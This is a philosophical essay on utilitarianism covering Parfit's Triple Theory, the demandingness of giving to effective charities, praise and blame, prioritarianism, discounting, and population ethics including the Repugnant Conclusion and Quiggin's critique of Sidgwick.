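Parfit hoped to show that the best moral theories agree. In the first two volumes of *On What Matters* (2011), he combined three of them in what he called the Triple Theory:

- According to his revised version of Kant's ethics, we ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept.
- According to rule consequentialism, we ought to follow the rules whose general acceptance would make things go best.
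- According to his revised version of Scanlon's view, we ought to follow the principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

Parfit argued that rule consequentialism leads to the same rules as Kantian contractualism, which favors the rules that everyone has sufficient reason to accept. Someone choosing rules for everyone, everywhere and for all time affects so many other people that she has sufficient reason to accept the impartially best ones, even if she and her family would do better under others. He thought these were the only rules that everyone would have sufficient reason to accept. Scanlon's view leads to the same rules only if it drops its ban on adding up different people's complaints.

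A rule forbidding surgeons to kill their patients would be among the best rules, so all parts of the theory condemn the surgeon. Act consequentialism does not condemn the surgeon, and Parfit left it out of the theory. De Lazari-Radek and Singer draw on his correspondence to show that he nonetheless considered it defensible. In the third volume, published in 2017, he tried to bring it closer to the views he had included.

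Parfit suggested that acts could be good or bad in themselves, apart from their consequences. Suppose a doctor's killing a patient is as bad in itself as five deaths. The patient's own death makes six, so killing one patient to save four is worse than letting the four die, and even an act consequentialist should condemn it. But if the doctor could prevent two such killings by committing one, she would prevent the equivalent of twelve deaths by causing the equivalent of six, so killing would have the better outcome. Hooker objects that most people think our duty not to harm anyone ourselves is stronger than our duty to prevent harm by others. Parfit replied that giving in to people who threaten to kill would encourage more threats, but Hooker points out that this is still a claim about results. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could not use Parfit's proposal anyway as long as they hold that only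 pain is bad in itself.

Parfit came to prefer rule consequentialism. One of his reasons was that life would go worse if most people were pure act consequentialists, since they would have no strong love for anyone in particular. Sidgwick's "enlightened few" suggest an obvious alternative, a society where most people accept common-sense rules and a small number aim directly at the best results. Parfit rejected it, arguing that "everyone ought to have the same moral beliefs". But a moral truth can hold for everyone even if it isn't best for everyone to believe it, and Hooker finds Parfit's argument surprising because Parfit had long distinguished which moral beliefs are true from which ones people ought to have.

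### Impartial reasons as a rival to morality

Parfit also tried to bring the theories closer by treating impartial rationality, like egoism, as a rival to morality. Someone could then accept the Triple Theory's moral rules and still think that impartial reasons sometimes count decisively against following them. Parfit had already written in 2016 that people who reject act consequentialism may have to admit this.

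In an article first published in 2020, de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that Parfit's proposal undermines morality, using his own example of terror bombing. Suppose a commander could frighten an enemy into surrender by bombing a town, which would kill 10,000 civilians but prevent 50,000 other deaths. On Parfit's proposal, she may conclude that the bombing is wrong but that she has decisive reason to order it, so its wrongness doesn't change her decision.

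They judge that Parfit's attempt to bridge the gap has "only limited success", and the commander's choice supports this. If her impartial reasons are decisive, she should do what act consequentialists recommend, and the rules of the Triple Theory no longer determine what she ought to do. If those reasons are not decisive, she should spare the town, and act consequentialists still disagree with her. Parfit's proposal lets both sides call the bombing wrong, but it doesn't bring them closer to agreeing on whether she should drop the bombs.

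## How much utilitarianism asks of the agent

Hardly anyone has to decide whether to bomb a town, but most people in rich countries could give away more money than they do. Suppose Irene, an accountant, earns $50,000 a year after tax, an ordinary income for a full-time worker in a rich country. GiveWell looks for the programs that do the most good per dollar. According to its *Our Top Charities*, the programs it recommends most highly saved a life in 2022–2024 for between roughly $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) and $5,500 (malaria nets).

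If Irene gives $5,000 to one of these programs instead of replacing her kitchen, she can expect to save about one child. A utilitarian will say she should. The same question then arises about her next $5,000. Suppose each halving of her income lowers her well-being that year by 1 unit, and a child who survives gains 250 units over a lifetime.

| Gift of $5,000 | Income left | Irene's loss | Child's gain |
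|---|---|---|---|
| First | $45,000 | 0.15 | 250 |
| Fifth | $25,000 | 0.26 | 250 |
| Ninth | $5,000 | 1.00 | 250 |

In principle, she must keep giving until the next dollar would hurt her as much as it would help someone else. The gifts in the table never reach that point. Even if saving a life cost ten times as much as GiveWell estimates, the ninth gift would still do 25 units of good for a loss of 1.

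The table leaves out that nobody can keep an accountant's job while living on $5,000 a year. If Irene gives $45,000 and loses her job, she saves nine children and then no more. If she keeps $20,000 and gives $30,000 every year, she saves twelve in two years. A utilitarian would therefore advise her to keep enough to stay healthy and employed, but she would still give away 60 percent of her income.

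She can't assume that other donors will soon make her money unnecessary. GiveWell expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026, but says near-term needs far exceed what it expects to raise. It recently granted $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and expects this to prevent about 67,000 deaths, or roughly one for every $4,100.

Singer argued in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) that we must give to the desperately poor unless we would otherwise spend the money on something of comparable moral importance. *Rethinking Demandingness* (Case 2016) quotes several philosophers who find such conclusions disturbing. Shelly Kagan says there is "simply no limit" to the sacrifices consequentialism might ask of us, and Liam Murphy says that just about everyone finds such demands absurd.

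Most people would say that Irene does more than her duty if she gives $10,000. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning good but not required. *The Demandingness Objection* explains that utilitarians who require the best outcome cannot count any act as supererogatory. They must say that Irene acts wrongly by keeping the other $20,000 she could spare.

### Praise and blame

Sidgwick writes that for a utilitarian it is always wrong to knowingly do anything other than what one believes will best promote universal happiness. But he thinks it is a separate question whether to blame someone who does less. Praising and blaming are acts too, so a utilitarian should judge them by their effects.

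Sidgwick observes that we naturally compare people with an average standard and admire whatever rises above it. He thinks people need praise as well as blame to do their best, so public opinion would have less influence if it only punished. Disapproval and remorse are also painful, so utilitarians have a reason not to use them where the gain is small or doubtful. He concludes that we should praise conduct that tends to produce more happiness than an average person's would in the same circumstances, and keep trying to raise the average.

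Suppose Irene gives $10,000 a year while her colleagues give almost nothing. If they admire her and two of them start giving $5,000 each, the three save about four children a year. If they tell her that she is letting four more children die, and she stops giving in disgust, the three save none.

Parfit excuses people for a different reason in his account of "blameless wrongdoing." In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines a mother, Clare, who can either give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one. She helps her child because she loves him. An act consequentialist must say this is wrong. But if she would do more harm by ceasing to love him, she ought to keep that love, and Parfit thinks we should not blame her for acting on it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think the idea fits within Sidgwick's framework, according to *Summary of The Point of View of the Universe*.

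Parfit's excuse covers fewer people than Sidgwick's. Irene may be in Clare's position if she spends $2,000 on music lessons for her son, but if she buys a more expensive car out of habit, she has no comparable motive worth protecting. Even then, Sidgwick could advise her colleagues to praise her for the $10,000 she gave.

### Hooker on conscience

Hooker objects that we normally decide whether someone deserves blame by asking whether her conduct warrants it, not what good blaming her would do. Mill also connected wrongness with punishment, saying that when we call an act wrong, we imply that the person ought to suffer for it through the law, other people's opinion or her own conscience.

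If we should decide whether to blame someone by the effects of blaming them, it may also be right to blame someone who has done nothing wrong. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept this in their book. They say that when someone rightly breaks a useful rule in secret and bad luck exposes the breach, the public should sometimes react with hostility, because otherwise people will think the rule no longer holds. Perhaps others should therefore criticize the general who secretly spares a deserter, even if he deserves no criticism for his decision.

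They tried to connect wrongness more closely to conscience, saying in the book that our own conscience ought to reproach us when we have done wrong. Hooker argues that this is inconsistent with the rest of their view, because blaming oneself is also an act with consequences. He imagines lying paralysed on his deathbed, unable to communicate, and finally realising that most of his behaviour failed to do the most good. Remorse would make his last days more miserable and help nobody.

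Singer and de Lazari-Radek conceded that someone in this condition could justifiably turn to any pleasant distraction from his moral failings. Sidgwick's remarks support this concession, since he counted remorse among the pains that a utilitarian has reason to avoid.

Hooker also rejects the suggestion that we should never blame people who do more good than average. Suppose most employers in a country beat their servants every day, and one beats his only on Sundays. He is better than average but still deserves blame. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that they didn't mean the suggestion as a rule without exceptions, and that blaming this man might well do some good. They add that our feelings about blame developed long before anyone could ask about its long-term effects, so we should not trust them here.

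They set aside the question of when to believe that someone is blameworthy without acting on that belief, and much of Hooker's objection depends on it. If everyone who falls short of the best is blameworthy, Irene is too, even if nobody should tell her so. If the standard for blameworthiness is lower, Hooker can ask again why that standard doesn't also determine what is wrong. Utilitarians could say that people are blameworthy only in the sense that blaming them would be useful, but that would weaken the meaning of "wrong", as in the sorbet example. *The Demandingness Objection* reports that many utilitarians think it misleading to treat their claims about what we ideally ought to do as claims about obligation in the ordinary sense.

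### What the fundraising evidence supports

Sidgwick's advice also depends on how people respond to praise and blame. Singer and de Lazari-Radek ask whether we should blame a wealthy woman who gives 10 percent of her income for not giving 20, 50 or 80 percent. They ask us to suppose that good research shows that praising people like her encourages others to give, while blaming them does the opposite. In a footnote, they admit that they know of no research establishing this. They cite a 2009 study by Jen Shang and Rachel Croson as evidence for the related claim that describing a demanding level of giving as the norm can deter donors and reduce the total raised.

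Shang and Croson ran their experiment during fund drives at a public radio station. When listeners phoned to donate, the person answering told some of them how much another member had given. The most effective figure was between the 90th and 95th percentile of past gifts, and it raised contributions by about 12 percent, or $13. The effect was significant for new members but not for renewing members.

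This supports the idea that an example well above the average can encourage people to give more. It is weak evidence about blame, because nobody criticized the callers for giving too little. The callers had already decided to phone, so the experiment could not show how many people a demanding standard would deter from donating. Someone who gives $13 more to a radio station may also react quite differently to a request for 60 percent of her income.

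### Has the gap widened?

Sidgwick thought utilitarianism required more self-sacrifice than common-sense morality. In *How much more demanding is utilitarianism than common sense morality?*, De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2013) agree with his general response but argue that the gap is wider now because conditions have changed so much since the Victorian era. They conclude that common-sense morality, not utilitarianism, should change. In their book, they point to the contrast between affluence and extreme poverty in today's world.

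Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence helps explain the change, since it lets a person give less weight to good that they are less able to bring about. A London clerk in 1874 had no practical way to protect a particular child in West Africa from malaria. GiveWell now estimates that protecting a child with preventive medicine costs about $7, and Irene can pay for it from her phone. The axiom therefore requires much more of her than it did of the clerk.

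But the gap alone doesn't show which side should change. A critic could say that if cheaper medicine turns a modest duty into a duty to give away 60 percent of one's income, that is another reason to reject utilitarianism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer need an argument that the critic's own moral beliefs support giving more.

Singer's best-known argument of this kind, from his 1972 article, begins with a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone thinks you should wade in, even if you ruin your clothes. Singer argues that it makes no moral difference whether the child is far away or whether other people could also help. This is a strong case for Irene's first gift, and perhaps for several more. It less clearly supports the sixth gift every year, because someone can agree that you must rescue the child in front of you and still doubt that you must spend most of your working life paying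 for rescues.

### Scalar utilitarianism

A utilitarian could also compare consequences without saying how much is required. Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, argues that consequentialists should evaluate acts "purely in terms that admit of degrees". On this view, giving $30,000 is better than giving $10,000, which is better than giving nothing, and there is no further fact about where Irene's duty ends.

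The view is attractive mainly because any dividing line between right and wrong seems arbitrary. If Irene's duty were to give 10 percent, she would act wrongly by giving 9 percent instead of 10, but not by giving 10 instead of 11, even though each choice withholds the same $500 from the same programs. Utilitarians who draw the line at the best act have a similar problem, because they must call it wrong to give $29,500 instead of $30,000, just as they call it wrong to give nothing.

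*Degrees and Demands* accepts much of the case against sharp lines but rejects Norcross's further claim that morality makes no demands. The article compares his view of morality to a doctor who tells a patient that an operation has a 90 percent long-term survival rate and that without it she will almost certainly die within a year, but refuses to say what she should do. Withholding advice may be proper when the patient is deciding about her own life. But if the patient is an unconscious child and a parent refuses the operation, the doctor will overrule the parent. The article explains this by saying that morality demands saving the child, and doesn't merely rank it above letting the child die.

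De Lazari-Radek and Singer see some merit in Norcross's scalar view, but think utilitarians have a reason not to adopt it because it is so radical. Presumably they fear that people would do less good if they gave up the ideas of right and wrong. That is a reason not to teach the view, but it doesn't show that the view is false. Since they defend esoteric morality, they could accept the scalar view privately and go on talking about duty in public.

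They object more directly in a passage that Hooker quotes from their book. They argue that ethics cannot do without the idea of what we ought to do, and that once we accept this idea, "right" and "demanded by morality" come "trailing close behind". Norcross can reply that people only need to know which acts they have more reason to do.

Case thinks this reply brings the original objection back. He imagines a burdensome law that everyone agrees is useless and nobody enforces. Such a law is hard to worry about, because it gives people no good reason to obey. Case suggests that critics of utilitarianism are really troubled by the implication that we have most reason, all things considered, to make huge sacrifices.

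Norcross has to explain why a scalar utilitarian should care about avoiding murder if no act is wrong. He says that the badness of an outcome gives us as much reason to avoid producing it as the wrongness of the act would. Case argues that if the badness of a death gives someone decisive reason not to murder for profit, the badness of the deaths Irene could prevent gives her decisive reason to donate. She then has as much reason to give up her money as she would if morality required it. Case makes a similar argument about satisficing consequentialism, on which an act is permissible if its outcome is good enough.

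Case argues that maximizing consequentialists can spare Irene guilt and blame just as Norcross does, since their theory does not imply that guilt is a fitting response to every wrong act. Smart, for example, wanted to replace the question of who is responsible with the question of whom it would be useful to blame.

Case's argument also limits Sidgwick's distinction, because even if Irene's colleagues praise her for giving $10,000, she still has as much reason as before to give the other $20,000. Some utilitarians could reply that her self-interested reasons sometimes outweigh her moral reasons. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can't give this reply, because they hold that all reasons for action are impartial. On their view, Irene has decisive reason to give the $20,000 even if nobody should blame her for keeping it.

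## Equality, priority and the number of people

The case for Irene's donations depends partly on the fact that an extra dollar does more for someone who has very few. This also gives utilitarians a general reason to want more equal incomes. If, as assumed in Irene's case, doubling an income adds one unit of well-being and halving it removes one, then moving $1,000 from someone with $64,000 to someone with $1,000 raises the poorer person's well-being by 1 unit and lowers the richer person's by about 0.02. In *Utilitarianism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer favour reducing inequality until the harm from lower productivity outweighs such gains.

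This is a reason to spread money more evenly, but not a reason to spread happiness more evenly. De Lazari-Radek and Singer illustrate the difference with a world of three people and two possible distributions of well-being.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Unequal | 15 | 1 | 0 | 16 |

The figures stand for well-being, so they already reflect how little A gains from extra money and how much B and C envy A. A utilitarian therefore has to prefer the unequal distribution, because its total is higher by 1. If the figures stood for thousands of dollars, a utilitarian would choose the equal distribution.

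### Sidgwick's tie-breaker

Sidgwick notes that the utilitarian principle does not tell us how to distribute a given amount of happiness. When two acts produce the same total for the same number of people, he would choose the more equal distribution. He thinks equality is the only principle of distribution that needs no special justification, because it must be reasonable to treat one person like another if we see no reason to treat them differently.

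Exact ties would be rare if we could measure happiness perfectly. But because our estimates are rough, Sidgwick expects that we will often see no difference between two totals, and we should then choose the more equal distribution. Hardly anyone could tell a total of 16 from one of 15, so in practice his follower might well choose the equal distribution in the table, though she could not do so if A had 30 units in the unequal one.

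Sidgwick's justification is incomplete, because people can be treated alike without being made equally happy. We could choose the unequal distribution and draw lots for the place with 15 units, which would give all three people the same chance. He needs a further reason to prefer equal outcomes to equal chances.

### The utility monster

The argument from the diminishing effect of money assumes that people are roughly alike. Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains enormously more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Suppose a bag of rice gives an ordinary person 1 unit of well-being but gives the monster 10, however much it has already eaten. To produce the greatest total well-being, we would have to give the monster all the rice, even though we would starve.

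Parfit replied that for this to be true of all humanity's resources, the monster's life would have to be millions of times as good as ours. We can't imagine such a life even dimly, so our reaction to it is poor evidence. But the economist Amartya Sen gave a more realistic case, in which a disabled person gets half as much well-being from any income as another person does. To maximize total well-being, we would have to give the disabled person less money, although he would be worse off even with an equal share.

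### Levelling down and the priority view

Egalitarians believe that inequality is bad in itself. Chappell explains that Parfit tests this belief by imagining a world divided into two halves that know nothing of each other, so nobody can envy the other half or abuse power over it. In one version of this world, half the people have a well-being of 100 and half have 200. In the other, everyone has 145. Many people prefer the second version, although its average is 5 units lower.

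Parfit's main objection to egalitarianism is that we could also make this world equal by reducing the happier half to 100. If inequality is bad in itself, this change must be an improvement in one respect, although it harms half the people and helps nobody. Egalitarians can answer that the loss of well-being makes the outcome worse overall. But they still have to say what is good about the change, since the people already at 100 would never know it had happened.

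On the priority view, what matters is how badly off someone is in absolute terms, not how she compares with others. Raising a person from 100 to 145 can be worth more than raising her from 145 to 200. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* defines the view as ranking outcomes by a sum of transformed well-being:

V = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

Each w is one person's lifetime well-being. The function g always rises with well-being, but more and more slowly. Square roots and logarithms both have this shape, but they lead to different evaluations of the divided world.

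| | Half at 100, half at 200 | Everyone at 145 |
|---|---|---|
| Average well-being | 150 | 145 |
| Average square root | 12.07 | 12.04 |
| Average logarithm (base 10) | 2.151 | 2.161 |

Both versions avoid the levelling-down objection, because reducing anyone's well-being always lowers the sum. But the equal world ranks higher only with the logarithm. The monster gets the same amount of rice as everyone else with logarithms, but still gets ten times as much with square roots.

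Chappell raises a problem that involves only one person. Suppose a man will have a life worth 100 if a coin lands heads and 50 if it lands tails. He can have either 10 extra units if it lands heads or 8 if it lands tails. For his own sake he should choose the 10. But on the square-root version the 8 units count for more, because he would be worse off when he received them. It is strange to call the 8 the better choice when it is worse for him and affects nobody else. A defender of the priority view could apply the extra weight to people's prospects instead of their final well-being, but the view would then no longer favour those who turn out to be unlucky.

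### Keeping to the unweighted sum

De Lazari-Radek and Singer's main objection to the priority view is that nobody can give a principled reason for giving benefits to the worse off any particular extra weight. In their example, A has 3 units, B has 2 and C has 1. We can give A and B 5 more units each, give B 2 more, or take 1 from A and give C 1 more. A utilitarian chooses the first option, which adds 10 units. Someone who gives very high priority to the worst off would help C, and someone who gives them more moderate priority might choose either of the others. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think any answer will seem "uncomfortably ad hoc".

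The disagreement between square roots and logarithms supports de Lazari-Radek and Singer's complaint, but uncertainty about the right weight does not show that the weight is zero. Hedonists also have to decide how much pleasure makes up for a given pain, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer do not think this difficulty refutes hedonism. They have a better reason for rejecting priority, which is Sidgwick's axiom that equal amounts of good matter equally, whoever has them. Prioritarians will reject the axiom, however, because they deny exactly this.

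Utilitarians can also try to explain why the priority view attracts us. Chappell cites experiments by Joshua Greene and Jonathan Baron suggesting that people apply what they know about money to units of well-being, which they have no practice thinking about. This could explain why 145 for everyone looks better than a mixture of 100 and 200. It would not explain the preference of someone who understands the difference between money and well-being and still wants to help the worst off first.

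De Lazari-Radek and Singer then concede that a utilitarian who admits she may be wrong can justify giving the worse off some extra weight as a compromise. Equally competent philosophers disagree about distribution, and Sidgwick thought such disagreement should reduce our confidence. Egalitarians and prioritarians both want to give the worse off more weight than utilitarians do, while De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that nobody proposes giving more weight to the better off.

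The compromise is sensible, but it is hard to limit it to questions of distribution. Equally competent philosophers think it wrong for the surgeon to kill her patient, and hardly anyone thinks the killing itself counts in the act's favour. By the same reasoning, utilitarians should give some weight to a rule against killing even when breaking it would do slightly more good.

### Does later happiness count for less?

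Sidgwick says that the time at which a person lives cannot affect the value of his happiness "from a universal point of view". This extends the axiom of prudence from different times in one life to different people. He allows us to give posterity less weight only because our effects on future people, and even their existence, are less certain.

*Summary of The Point of View of the Universe* notes that some economists, including Ludwig von Mises, have proposed discounting the future. If we discounted happiness itself by 3 percent a year, one person's happiness today would count as much as that of 19 equally happy people a century from now, or 2.6 million people in 500 years. Preventing one death today would then be more important than stopping a leak of buried waste that would kill two million people in 500 years.

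Discounting for uncertainty has much milder effects. If humanity has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying out each year, there is still about a 60 percent chance that someone will be alive in 500 years. It can also be reasonable to discount future money, because people who are richer by then will gain less from each dollar.

*Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears 2023) mentions an objection from physics to discounting happiness merely because it comes later. According to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about how much time separates two events. Someone who discounts in this way must therefore say either that the value of happiness depends on the observer's speed or that one observer's measurements are privileged.

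### More people or happier people

Our choices also affect how many people there will be. Sidgwick assumes that human lives contain more pleasure than pain on average, since most people treat death as one of the worst evils. If the population could grow without lowering average happiness, he thinks utilitarians should want as many people as possible.

Sidgwick says that when population growth reduces average happiness, we should weigh what the additional people gain against what everyone else loses. He concludes that population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as great as possible. He says economists of Malthus's school often seemed to assume that the aim was to maximize average happiness.

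| | People | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller population | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Larger population | 150 | 8 | 1,200 |

The smaller population is better on the average view, and the larger one is better on the total view. Suppose the same 100 people exist in both cases. If the population grows, they lose 2 units each, or 200 in all, while the 50 additional people have 8 units each, or 400 in all. Sidgwick would therefore choose the larger population.

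Sidgwick would not want the population to grow for ever. If average happiness kept falling by 2 for every 50 additional people, the total would peak at 1,225 with 175 people and fall back to 1,000 with 250. Economists soon took up the problem. Francis Edgeworth's *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879) set out to find the distribution of means and labour, and the quality and number of the population, that would produce the most happiness.

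### The Repugnant Conclusion

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit drew a consequence of the total view that Sidgwick does not discuss. For any population of at least ten billion people who all have excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members had lives "barely worth living". If each of the ten billion has a welfare level of 100, their total is one trillion. A population with a welfare level of 0.01 per person would need just over 100 trillion people to exceed that. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains, the total view implies that a large enough gain in numbers can make up for any loss in the quality of people's lives.

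Parfit compared this population to another utility monster. Its enormous total well-being comes from the number of lives rather than the quality of one life, so we cannot dismiss it as unimaginable.

Rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid the conclusion. Chappell sets out an argument that reaches it by small steps. The figures here illustrate one round of that argument.

| | Original 100 people | Additional 100 people | Total |
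|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 each | do not exist | 1,000 |
| Add people | 11 each | 3 each | 1,400 |
| Share equally | 8 each | 8 each | 1,600 |

Suppose there are 100 people, each with 10 units of welfare. Adding 100 more people, who have 3 units each and lives worth living, raises the original people to 11. Equalizing everyone at 8 then gives each new person 5 more units and takes only 3 from each of the others. If both changes are improvements, and "better than" is transitive, an outcome with 200 people at 8 is better than one with 100 at 10. Repeating the argument leads to the conclusion that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better still.

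Egalitarians and prioritarians have more reason than utilitarians to welcome the second change. They could stop the argument only by objecting to the first change, perhaps because it introduces inequality or makes the world as a whole less excellent. But everyone who would exist in either case has a self-interested reason to prefer that change.

Parfit tried to avoid the conclusion by suggesting that worlds with different numbers of people are only imprecisely comparable. If so, adding lives of very slight value might not make a world better. On this view, a vast population with such lives is no better than ten billion people with excellent lives, but it may not be worse either, though most people think it is.

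### What is wrong with averages

De Lazari-Radek and Singer reject the average view with a story about two continents. A billion people live in Paradise at a happiness level of 99. They discover Halcyon, where another billion people live at 90 because the weather is a little worse. The discovery delights the people of Paradise, who rise to 100, but their statisticians report that the world's average happiness has fallen from 99 to 95. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think it absurd to call this a change for the worse.

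The story contains a slip, because Halcyon existed before anyone in Paradise knew about it. The true average before the discovery was 94.5, so the discovery raised it. We should instead compare a world containing both continents with one in which Halcyon never existed. The average view implies that the world with Halcyon is worse, which is still hard to believe, because Halcyon's people have wonderful lives and harm nobody.

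The average view has worse implications when people suffer. Parfit imagined a hell whose inhabitants know that any children they have will suffer slightly less than they do. If 1,000 people are at −100 and have 1,000 children at −99, the average rises to −99.5, so the average view counts the children's births as an improvement.

On the average view, adding someone who suffers can even be better than adding happy people. If ten people each have a welfare level of 10, adding one person at −1 reduces the average to 9, while adding ten people at 5 reduces it to 7.5. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion.

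Averaging also makes the value of a new life depend on people who died long ago. Suppose a couple expect their child to have a life at welfare level 7. If the average for everyone who has ever lived is 6, the birth raises it. But if archaeologists find that the ancient Egyptians were so happy that the average is really 8, the birth lowers it. Surely the couple don't need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were to decide whether to have a child. Tarsney and colleagues report that McMahan first raised this objection in 1981 and that Parfit added the Egyptian example.

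The philosopher Kalle Grill proposed averaging well-being within each generation and then adding up the averages. Tarsney and colleagues reply that an ancient Mesoamerican would still have to consider the Egyptians of her own time, whom she could neither reach nor hear of. They also give an example in which Grill's method ranks an outcome higher even though everyone is worse off. In the first outcome, two people with lives worth 21 and 31 are born early, and one with a life worth 11 is born later. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. In the second outcome, each life is worth 1 unit less, and the person whose life was worth 21 is born later instead of early. The averages are then 30 and 15, which add up to 45.

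### Tännsjö's defence

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö accepts the total view and its consequences. *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2002) denies that the conclusion is repugnant. He thinks we picture the vast population as living in misery, when its lives may be much like those of privileged people today. He suggests that our good and bad moments nearly cancel out, so even fortunate lives may be only just worth living. In *Why Derek Parfit Had Reasons to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020), he also defends a series of steps like those in the table, on the grounds that the people affected by each change gain from it as a group and the people it adds are grateful to be alive.

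The argument from steps is the stronger of the two. The claim about our own lives depends on a much lower estimate of ordinary happiness than Sidgwick's. Setting a higher standard for a life worth living also creates a new problem, because on the total view, enough lives that fall just short of the standard are worse than any given number of horrible lives. If lives only slightly worse than a comfortable modern one fall short, enough of them would be worse than a billion lives of torture.

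In their 2014 book, de Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that the numbers may be too large for our intuitions to handle. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, similarly argues that several factors may distort our reaction. Parfit (2016) accepts that people can underestimate very large numbers, as when they doubt what natural selection can achieve over millions of years, but he denies that this is why most of us resist the conclusion. He thinks we resist it because we believe that no number of such lives would be better than many excellent ones. This is a reasonable answer to the point about numbers, but it does not address the argument from steps.

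### People who might never exist

De Lazari-Radek and Singer do not fully commit to the total view. Like Sidgwick, they reject the average view, but they find the Repugnant Conclusion troubling and doubt that any theory can fit all our intuitions. They add that every moral theory faces the problem, since each should specify when governments ought to encourage larger families.

One alternative is the prior existence view, which counts only those who already exist or will exist whatever we do. De Lazari-Radek and Singer see its appeal, because someone who never exists cannot suffer a loss. But they think the universe would contain less value if no intelligent beings lived rich lives in it. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), they argue that even people who find the prior existence view more plausible should allow for being wrong, perhaps by giving a possible future life 10 percent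 of the value of a similar existing life.

Even this small weight matters if humanity could survive for a very long time. At 10 percent, 100 trillion possible lives count as much as 10 trillion existing ones, more than a thousand times the present population. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that reducing the risk of extinction will often be highly cost-effective, provided we know how to do it. Singer wrote in the *Guardian* in 2023 that we should balance this aim against addressing present problems, because we can be much more confident of helping people now.

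The 10 percent is only an illustration, but any fixed weight is open to the complaint they make about the priority view. A fixed weight also brings back the problem of replaceability. If only the weighted total counts, then at 10 percent, creating eleven happy people would be better than saving one existing person with as much happiness ahead of her as each of them.

### Did Sidgwick lead utilitarians astray?

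The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks utilitarians should never have counted possible people. In a blog post of January 2026, *Utilitarianism: it all went wrong with Sidgwick*, he argues that the early utilitarians wanted public policies to benefit existing people and the children actually born to them. They supported limiting population, and Francis Place took legal risks in the 1820s to publish information about contraception. Quiggin says Sidgwick turned this public philosophy into a theory of individual ethics and added hypothetical people to the total, asserting these points without really arguing for them.

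Quiggin is right that Sidgwick adopts the total view, but Sidgwick does give a short argument for it. If the ultimate end is happiness on the whole, and any individual's happiness matters only as part of that whole, then the happiness of additional people is part of it too. Someone who thinks happiness matters only because it is good for people who exist anyway will reject the starting point, and Sidgwick says nothing there to persuade them.

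Sidgwick also did not claim to be continuing an established doctrine. He wrote that the conflict between numbers and average happiness had "never been formally noticed" and that many utilitarians had overlooked it. This makes it doubtful that Bentham and Mill had deliberately excluded possible people. Their support for birth control doesn't settle the matter, because they accepted Malthus's claim that unlimited growth would reduce most people to bare subsistence. Someone who wants the greatest total will also want to limit the population once it passes 175 people in the example above.

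The charge about individual ethics is weaker, because Mill had already defined utilitarianism as a theory about which actions are right. Bentham's contemporary William Godwin had gone further, arguing that you should rescue a great author from a fire rather than a chambermaid, even if the maid were your own mother. Quiggin describes three errors in his post, but he withdrew one quotation after failing to find it in Sidgwick's book.

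In a comment on the post, the philosopher Chris Bertram objects that we cannot separate the children who will actually be born from hypothetical ones. A change in policy affects when people meet and conceive, so after a few generations different people will have been born. Quiggin answers with the example of a couple deciding whether to have a child. He says they should ask whether the family would be happier with the child or without. If they have the child, its happiness counts equally with theirs, but if they don't, they need not give any weight to a child who never exists.

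This leaves open what it means for a family to be happier. Suppose each parent's happiness would be 10 without the child, and 9 with a child whose happiness is 8. The family's total would rise from 20 to 26, while its average would fall from 10 to about 8.7. Comparing totals gives Sidgwick's answer. Quiggin seems closer to comparing averages, since he notes with approval that economists nearly always do this when they compare populations. But if he compares averages, he has to explain why the parents in Parfit's hell should not have children.

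Quiggin's reply to Bertram also contains a more promising defence. He thinks Sidgwick was wrong to look for a rigorous theory that applies to every case, because such theories end in impossibility results. On this view, a utilitarian could trust utilitarianism for fixed populations and admit that it gives no reliable answer about vast imaginary ones. This would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but it would not help a government decide whether to pay people to have more children, the kind of question that prompted Quiggin's post.
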